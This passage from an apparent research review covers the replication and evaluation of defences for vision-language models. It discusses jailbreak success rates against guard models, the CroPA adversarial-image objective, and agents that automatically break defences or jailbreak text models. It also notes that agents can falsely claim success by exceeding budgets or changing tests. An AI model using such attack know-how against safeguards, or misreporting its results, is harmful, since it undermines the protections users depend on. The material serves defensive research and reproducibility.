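| LlavaGuard | 21.4 | 9.2 | 56.3 | 12.1 |
| QGuard | 18.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
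| Llama-Guard-4 | 21.6 | 9.4 | 55.7 | 1.3 |
| CIDER | 3.2 | 9.2 | 55.5 | 10.1 |
| MLLM-Protector | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| ShieldLM | 21.1 | 9.1 | 56.3 | 7.2 |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 19.9 | 7.6 |

No defence is best against all four attacks. JailGuard does best against CS-DJ but hardly affects MML. QGuard has the lowest average attack success rate, at 5.6%, but an attacker who chose CS-DJ would succeed 18.7% of the time. MLLM-Protector's highest rate is 14.9%, so it looks slightly safer against an attacker who can choose the attack. Jia and colleagues describe ShieldLM's rates as consistently low, at about 8% to 21%, but their table shows that it barely reduces MML's success.

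The percentages are consistent with a test of about 1,500 requests, which gives a margin of error of roughly two points around 20%. Llama-Guard-4's small improvement against CS-DJ could therefore be due to chance. All the defences faced the same four attacks, none of which was adaptive. The main results also don't include refusal rates for harmless requests, so readers can't tell from them how much QGuard or MLLM-Protector reduces the model's usefulness.

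Jia and colleagues tested the other two defences on LLaVA-1.5. VLGuard retrains the model on safety examples, and CoCa adjusts the probabilities of the model's next words. The HIMRD attack succeeded 20.2% of the time without a defence, 1.2% with VLGuard and 0.3% with CoCa. The CS-DJ attack never succeeded even without a defence, so its results couldn't show whether either defence helped. A weak model may also fail to give a detailed harmful answer because it lacks the ability, not because it is safe.

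In their text, Jia and colleagues report that VLGuard raised MML's success rate from 0.93% to 1.73%, and they suggest that retraining can create new weaknesses. Their table gives 0.67% and 1.13%. With 1,500 requests, the table's rates would mean 10 and 17 harmful answers, a difference that could easily be chance.

Rando and colleagues warn that a shared judge can also favour some defences over others. Llama-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-4 are defences in this comparison, while *MultiBreak* used a version of Llama Guard as a judge. If a study used the same version as both defence and judge, the defence would block every answer that the judge would flag. The measured attack success rate would then be 0%, even if harmful answers got past both.

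### Closed models that change or disappear

An outsider can store an open model's weights and test them years later, but a closed model stays on its provider's computers, where the provider can change it without notice, withdraw it or add hidden filters. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models partly because of such changes. It also reports that submitting harmful requests for judging often led to suspended accounts.

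This can affect published results within months, as it did with the GPT-4o comparison. Jia and colleagues published it in December 2025 and identified the model only as GPT-4o, although they gave dated version names for some other closed models. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, ChatGPT stopped offering GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. OpenAI kept it available to programmers through its API, but anyone repeating the test there would have to guess which version to use.

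OpenAI has also withdrawn an earlier image-reading model, gpt-4-vision-preview, from the API. A developer who requested it got an error saying the model had been deprecated, according to the forum post *Has GPT-4 Vision Preview been replaced or removed?* On its Azure service, Microsoft planned to upgrade customers' copies automatically to a different version of GPT-4, and warned in *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* that this would break some preview features. The upgrade is more harmful to research than the error, because a program that keeps running on a new model can produce a false comparison.

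Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 24 November 2026 describes "chat-latest" as a name for the newest ChatGPT model, which is regularly updated. A dated name is better for reproducing results, but only until the model is shut down. According to *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI scheduled gpt-4o-search-preview-2025-03-11 to shut down on 23 July 2026, about 16 months after the date in its name.

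Hidden filters are harder to detect. If a provider adds one after a paper appears, a rerun may show fewer harmful answers and make the paper's defence look better than it was, so the outsider should also repeat the test without any defence. If CS-DJ no longer succeeds about 23% of the time on plain GPT-4o, the new figures for the defences aren't comparable with the old ones. Authors can reduce the problem by also testing each defence on an open model.

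### What authors should release

Besides the code and settings that any defence needs, a paper on harmful answers should come with:

- The full answer to every request, with and without the defence, including refusals.
- The judge's exact version, its prompt, its raw scores and the threshold for harm.
- Human labels for a sample of flagged and unflagged answers under each defence, with the labelling instructions.
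- Refusal rates on harmless requests, with the requests themselves.
- The dates of the tests and the full version name of any closed model.

The full answers matter most when a model or judge is no longer available. Nobody can generate the same answers again without the model, but a new judge or a group of people can still score the saved ones. Raw scores let readers apply a stricter or looser definition of harm.

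The labelling instructions are needed because human standards differ too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an answer that would fail in practice could still count as harmful if the model had tried to comply, while *FinSafetyBench* counted an answer as harmful only if it gave help that someone could act on. Labellers should also work without knowing which defence produced an answer, as they did for *SARSteer*.

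Labelling every flagged answer is often practical. In the worked example, 1,500 requests would produce 270 flagged answers, and labelling them all would remove the false alarms. Labelling a random sample of the other 1,230 would then make it possible to estimate how many harmful answers the judge missed.

### Withholding harmful text

Publishing every answer could spread the instructions a safeguard is meant to block. A detailed and accurate answer about a weapon could do real damage, but vague or incorrect answers from a small open model add little to what anyone could generate at home. *Coin Flip* published its labelled data openly.

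For more dangerous material, authors could publish the scores, labels and refusals, and give the full answers only to researchers who ask. Removing only the dangerous passages is less useful, because a judge has to assess those passages. Authors could also publish a hash of each answer, so that anyone who later receives the text can check that it hasn't been changed.

Access on request can fail if it depends on the authors' goodwill, as Carlini's unanswered emails about Sabre show. A university or safety institute could instead hold the files, publish its conditions for access, set a deadline for replies and give a written reason for each refusal. It should assess applicants' security and purpose, not whether they are likely to criticise the paper.

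## Replication by an independent team, with and without the authors' code

A team that reruns the authors' code tests only that program, while a team that writes its own program from the paper tests whether the method, as described, produces the result. The two programs can differ. For example, nobody who built Sabre from its paper would have included the rounding step that its authors later called part of the defence.

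### What a fresh implementation tests

If a new program written from the paper's description reproduces the published result, the description was complete enough and the result doesn't depend on a quirk of the authors' code. If the results differ, either the method or the new program could be at fault. A robustness result depends on both a defence and an attack, so replacing them one at a time helps to find the cause. The robust accuracies below are invented to show two typical patterns.

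| Defence code | Attack code | If the original attack was weak | If the paper left out a detail of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' | Authors' | 60% | 60% |
| Authors' | New | 20% | 59% |
| New | Authors' | 58% | 20% |
| New | New | 19% | 20% |

A team that built everything from scratch would see only the bottom row, where the two cases look almost the same, so it would need the authors' code to tell them apart.

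The missing detail can be as small as one white-space token. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) includes a case study of an attack on Llama 2, a text model. The software that prepares the model's input omits the token even when the template is correct, so the tester has to insert it by hand.

### Raff's attempt to rebuild 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) is the largest record of replication without code in machine learning. It reports Raff's own attempts to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He excluded papers whose code he had looked at before succeeding, and papers by close colleagues or friends. He succeeded with 162 of the 255 (63.5%).

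He counted a paper as a success if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims with his own code. For claims about speed, the same order of magnitude was enough. For comparisons between methods, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to agree with the paper. As a last resort, he accepted numbers that were within 10% of the published ones or better than them.

That standard is too loose for robustness. If it allows a difference of 10% of the reported value, a replication of FARE's 32.4% would pass with any result from 29.2% to 35.6%, although FARE led TeCoA by only half a percentage point. Accepting "better" numbers is also risky, because higher robust accuracy may only be the result of a weaker attack.

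Reproduction succeeded much more often when authors replied to questions. Raff contacted authors about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied (85%), but only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. This doesn't prove that the authors' advice made the difference, since authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and a reply may encourage the person doing the work to continue. Raff also seems to have written mostly about papers that gave him trouble, since his success rate was 46% for those 50 papers and 68% for the other 205.

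Raff found that whether authors had released code did not predict successful replication (p = 0.213). If the two were unrelated, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in five. Raff could imagine code release being linked to either more or less success, because authors who publish code may care more about replication but may also leave details out of the paper that readers can find in the code.

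Raff found that releasing code doesn't make a paper's written description any easier to implement. This doesn't support the case against requiring code, although people sometimes use it that way, because Raff never used the code and so couldn't measure how much it helps someone who does. A conference that wants replication both with and without the original code has to ask for the code and a complete description.

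The strongest predictor was readability, which he measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he had mostly implemented it. He reproduced all 45 papers that needed only one reading. The measure is partly circular, because a paper that is easy to implement will need fewer readings. Papers that stated their hyperparameters (settings such as the step size) were also more likely to be reproduced, and this criterion is easier to apply to a defence paper. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to repeat adversarial training from scratch, as in ΔCLIP.

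Raff was the only implementer, and he chose papers that interested him, many of them for a software library he was writing. Some described common algorithms that others had already implemented and explained in lecture notes. All the papers predate CLIP. His 63.5% success rate is therefore a poor forecast for VLM defences, but anyone who has tried to rebuild one will recognise his reasons for failure: ambiguous notation, missing steps, gradients left for the reader to derive and unstated settings. He rarely suspected that a result was false.

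### *Revisiting CroPA*, a check of an attack on VLMs

Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, checked an attack on chat models that read images. CroPA, published by Luo and colleagues in 2024, looks for one altered image that makes a model output a chosen text whatever question accompanies it. It does this by altering the question as well during the search:

min over δᵥ of max over δₜ of L( f(xᵥ + δᵥ, xₜ + δₜ), T )

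Here xᵥ is the image, xₜ the question, T the chosen text and L a loss that is low when the model outputs T. The attacker changes the image by δᵥ to lower the loss and the question by δₜ to raise it, so the changed image has to produce T even with questions that make this difficult. The attacker then discards δₜ and uses only the changed image.

The team ran the authors' public code with its original settings, so most of the study is a reproduction in the sense used here. The code for two of the models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, hit several errors and needed considerable debugging. The authors did not reply to the team, and an issue the team raised on their code page was still open when the study was published.

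CroPA's main claim held up. On OpenFlamingo, with "unknown" as the chosen text, CroPA succeeded 77.1% of the time. An ordinary attack succeeded 61.0% of the time when it used many questions without altering them, and 28.7% when it used a single question. CroPA had the highest overall success rate for all six chosen texts. It still led, 66.4% to 57.3%, when the model saw two example images first, though its success at changing captions fell from 42.0% to 3.0%.

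The claim that CroPA's success keeps rising with more attack steps held only in part. The overall rate rose as in the original paper, but the rates for individual tasks were unstable, even with the original authors' code and settings. The original authors hadn't said which model they used for this experiment, so Mittal and colleagues had to choose one. They still marked the claim as reproduced, though "partly reproduced" would have been more accurate. They also tested Luo and colleagues' suggestion that computing the perturbation over several images would make it work on new ones, and found that it worked poorly without further modification.

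About half the study presents improvements to CroPA, including a better starting point for the search, and these results need a separate check. Sixteen of the success rates for the existing attacks on BLIP-2 are identical, to four decimal places, to those the paper gives for Flamingo. Two different models are very unlikely to match so exactly, so someone probably copied the rows or mislabelled a table. This makes the comparison between the improved and old attacks on BLIP-2 unreliable for the two chosen texts concerned.

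Checking an attack is easier than checking a defence. A successful attack produces images that anyone can run through the model, and a successful rerun confirms that the attack works on those images. A defence, however, can pass a rerun simply because the attack used to test it is too weak. *Revisiting CroPA* is encouraging about the state of released code, but it replicates an attack, so it provides no evidence about defences.

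A search of preprints posted since January 2025 found no comparable study devoted to a VLM defence, though a single search could easily miss one. The closest work comes from researchers with competing methods. Later papers rerun TTC to compare it with a new defence, and Su and Balogh attacked it for the same reason.

### Leaderboards as standing replication

A maintained leaderboard applies the same test to every defence, so nobody has to organise a separate replication for each. The best-known one for image classifiers is RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its standard tool is AutoAttack, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* attributes part of the improvement in classifier research to public leaderboards with consistent datasets and to fixed perturbation budgets such as 8/255.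 Shared software also removed the noise caused by slight differences between implementations.

An entry is most useful when the defence's authors share the trained model and someone else runs the attack. If the authors ran AutoAttack themselves, the entry is still a self-reported result in a standard format, so readers need to know who ran the attack.

A fixed attack would overstate the robustness of defences it does not suit, so RobustBench's rules sensibly call for defences that generally have non-zero gradients, are deterministic and run no optimisation at inference. These conditions would exclude TTC for both its noise and its counterattack, and ReACT-CLIP for its noise. Fine-tuned encoders such as FARE and TeCoA would qualify if the class names and templates were also fixed. A similar leaderboard for CLIP would therefore leave out most of the defences that need checking most.

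The papers on CLIP defences discussed so far each report results from their own evaluation instead of a shared leaderboard. The comparison of 15 chat-model defences by Jia and colleagues is closer to a leaderboard, but its four attacks weren't designed against the defences. A leaderboard for CLIP would also have to supply the test images and preprocessing, because teams currently report different clean accuracies even for an undefended model.

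A leaderboard could accept test-time defences if it also accepted attacks. Anyone who lowered a defence's score would submit the altered images, and the maintainers would check that the alterations stay within the allowed budget and run the images through the stored model. Running them takes one pass per image, or several for a random defence, however long the attack took to find. The score would then be the lowest accuracy anyone had demonstrated, and readers could see how many people had tried to lower it.

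### What AI agents can do

Agents built on language models can already do some of this work. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave agents the code for each image defence and 1,000 images to alter. In the version published at ICML in July 2025, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the defences implemented in real research code and 87% of simplified ones written as teaching exercises.

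The gap between results on the exercises and on real defences varied with the model. Claude Opus 4 did only slightly better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises (79% against 75%) but broke more than twice as many real defences (30% against 13%), so a test on tidy code alone would have missed most of the improvement.

An earlier version of the benchmark, from March 2025, includes a breakdown of where agents failed. The best single agent at that time, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, worked on 51 implementations in four stages:

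- It got 31 to classify an image correctly in the form an attack needs.
- It obtained gradients from 22.
- A one-step attack worked on 13.
- A many-step attack worked on 11.

No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. The agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. Giving an agent the defence's paper as well as its code didn't help, and sometimes made its results worse. Carlini and colleagues report that these runs cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

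"Broke" here means that accuracy under attack fell below half of clean accuracy. This rule is reasonable for scoring agents but poor for judging a paper. If a paper reports 80% clean and 35% robust accuracy, its defence counts as broken when an agent merely confirms those figures, whereas a defence with the same clean accuracy and a claimed robust accuracy of 75% counts as unbroken even if an attack reduces it to 45%. The benchmark also includes simplified versions of some defences, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack on a simplified version isn't conclusive evidence against the original.

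Newer agents can both apply known attacks and invent new ones. *Claudini* (ICML 2026) describes agents that repeatedly modified and tested attacks on text models, starting from a library of more than 30 existing methods. According to the abstract, their best attack on one model trained to resist malicious instructions succeeded every time, while the best earlier automated method succeeded 82% of the time. Because these results are for text models, they don't show how well the same agents would do against a defence for CLIP. They do suggest that the 2025 figures underestimate what agents can do now.

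Agents can also write a defence's code from the paper alone. Paper2Code, a system of several language-model agents, does this, and Hicsonmez and colleagues report that it achieves an overall replication rate of roughly 45% on a public benchmark. Such benchmarks can give partial credit, so this may not mean that 45% of papers were fully replicated. The rate also isn't comparable with Raff's 63.5%, because the papers and the standard of success were different.

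Agents still have difficulty getting existing code to run. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (March 2026), an agent read each artifact's instructions, ran commands and tried to correct the errors. It set up 28% of the security artifacts that people had managed to run. The full set of tools correctly classified the reproducibility of more than 72% of papers. That figure should be compared with a baseline, because on a set where 70% of papers fail, a program that rejected every paper would be right 70% of the time.

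### Errors in automated checks

An agent may wrongly report that it has broken a defence because it exceeded the perturbation budget, attacked a faulty copy of the defence or changed the test. All three are easy to detect if a separate program that the agent can't edit measures how much each image was changed, runs the images through the original defence and computes the final score.

An agent's failure to break a defence is harder to interpret than a success. In one run, an agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented step that added up the pixel values, which gave the attack a gradient but not a useful direction. In other runs, the agent had a correct copy of a randomised defence but didn't recognise it, because the outputs never matched exactly. Readers can find such errors in the agents' logs, which Carlini's website provides in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial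 Example Defenses*.

A small calculation shows how little a failed attack can mean. Suppose 80% of new defences are breakable and an agent breaks 37% of those. If it fails on a particular defence, the chance that the defence is breakable is

0.8 × 0.63 / (0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2) ≈ 72%

so the failure has lowered it by only eight points. With an agent that broke 90% of breakable defences, the same failure would lower it to about 29%.

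*Claudini* recommends treating attacks by such agents as the minimum that any new defence must survive. This is a good minimum because the test costs less than a researcher's time and a successful attack is easy to confirm. Survival does not guarantee that a defence is robust, however. Authors could run many agents and report only the weakest, so they should publish every run.

### A protocol for one defence

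The steps below suit a defence of CLIP with released code. Two people should share the work, because someone who has read the code can no longer test whether the paper alone is enough to reproduce the results.

1. **Fix the claim and the criteria.** Write down the model, data, budget, attacker's knowledge and number under test, together with the rule for agreement described earlier. State in advance what result would refute the claim. Deposit the document somewhere that records the date.
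2. **Run the release.** One person installs the code, logs every change needed to make it work and reproduces the published evaluation.
3. **Reimplement the core.** The other person writes the defence from the paper alone and lists every detail they had to guess. For a test-time defence, this means the steps between the image and the answer. CLIP itself can come from the usual library.
4. **Compare the two versions.** Run both on the same clean images and the same attacked images. Look for the first step at which their outputs differ, then open the code and find out which guess was wrong.
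5. **Attack adaptively.** Design the attack against the authors' version, then test the images on both. Use an agent as an extra attacker if one is available.
6. **Contact the authors.** Ask specific questions as they arise and record the dates. Before publication, send the authors the attacked images and a script that classifies them, and allow a fixed time for a reply, such as four weeks.
7. **Publish everything.** Include the failed attempts, both implementations, the images, the logs and, with permission, the authors' reply.

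The order of steps 2 and 3 doesn't matter as long as the two people don't discuss the code. If only one person is available, they should write the reimplementation first.

*VisInject* (2026), a study of attacks on VLMs, is a good example to follow for the last step. Its release offers three ways to check the results. A reader can recompute every figure from stored judgements, without paying for any model, to find errors in the calculation. Calling the judge model again would expose invented judgements, and having a different model judge the answers shows how far the results depend on one judge.

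### Three kinds of failure

Reports of failed replications often run together three results that support very different conclusions.

| Result | What the team has to show | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Could not run | A log of the attempts, the software versions and the time spent | Nothing about robustness. The release is incomplete, out of date or too hard to use |
| Number not matched | The defence runs, but the score falls outside the margin set in advance | The published number is unconfirmed until someone finds the cause |
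| Claim refuted | Altered images within the budget that the authors' own defended model gets wrong, in numbers that contradict the claim | The claim is false for that model and those images |

Most failures are probably of the first two kinds. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, only about 20% of the code that Olszewski and colleagues tested in their security study gave the published results. This doesn't show that the other papers' claims were false.

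Refuting a robustness claim can require little statistical analysis. Suppose a paper reports 60% robust accuracy on 1,000 named images for a deterministic defence. If an outsider alters 700 of them within the perturbation budget so that they fool the released model, robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is at most 30%. This bound has no margin of error because the test covers the same images. A randomised defence needs the repeated runs described earlier.

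A successful attack on a reimplementation shows only that the reimplementation is vulnerable, until someone shows that it behaves like the original. The protocol therefore has the team attack the authors' version. If the authors have not released their code, the team can say that the method as described failed, and the authors can respond by releasing it.

TTC's published number covers only oblivious attackers, who don't know about the defence. A successful adaptive attack therefore doesn't contradict that number, only its use as evidence of robustness against attackers who know about the defence.

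The table has no row for a confirmed defence because no finite set of attacks can confirm one. If the defence survives, the team should list the attacks it tried, the computing time and the hours of work.

### Labour and computing time

Published figures allow only a rough estimate of how much work replication takes. At 1,800 working hours a year, the eight person-years that Olszewski and colleagues spent come to about 19 hours per paper, or 48 if only the 298 papers that had code are counted.

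Reimplementing a defence takes much longer than running its released code. At the ratio Athalye and colleagues reported, a team that needs one week for the attack might need five to rebuild the defence. With a few days to run the release and a week for correspondence and writing, one defence would take about two months of one person's time. A test-time defence for CLIP should take less, because the model is public and nobody has to train anything. The worst cases take far longer. Raff worked on one paper, on and off, for four and a half years before he succeeded.

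Computing time depends mostly on whether the model generates text. The adaptive attack on ReACT-CLIP sketched earlier would take about 42 hours on one GPU for 1,000 images. Mittal and colleagues needed more than six hours to run CroPA on 50 images, which nearly filled their GPU's 48 gigabytes of memory. At that pace, a single attack on 1,000 images would take over 120 hours, and a serious test needs several attacks. Their README, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *revisting_cropa*, recommends a GPU with at least 40 gigabytes. The team writes that a shortage of computing power repeatedly delayed the work and ruled out some experiments.

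### Who would publish and pay for the work

Two months is a long time to spend on a result that may be hard to publish. Carlini and colleagues write that researchers typically don't regard breaking a single defence as a contribution. Researchers who publish attacks instead look for a weakness that defeats eight, ten or thirteen defences at once. They therefore have little reason to examine one defence closely, and even less to report that it held up.

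Some venues accept replications. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a track at the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research for papers that publicly implement and validate a paper the journal has already accepted. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge gave *Revisiting CroPA* its best paper award in 2025, according to the README on Ecosyste.ms. But about half of that paper is new attack methods, and the duplicated numbers are in that half. If replicators believe they need a new method to get published, they will have less time to check either the replication or the new method.

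A refutation also has to reach the people who use the original result. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a study that found that only 0.05% of AI and machine-learning publications are retracted, and that retracted papers are often still cited. Conferences could help by linking to replications, including successful ones, from the original paper's page.

Authors may benefit from making their work easy to check. Papers with public code at the five conferences in the survey had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation, and better-known groups may release code more often.

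Volunteers can replicate a small test-time defence, which needs one GPU and some time. Replications that involve chat models or large training runs need someone to pay for the computing. A company that plans to rely on a defence has the clearest reason to pay, but it may keep the result to itself. Research funders and public safety institutes have more reason to publish. They could pay to replicate the few defences that other papers most often build on, and agree in advance to publish the outcome.
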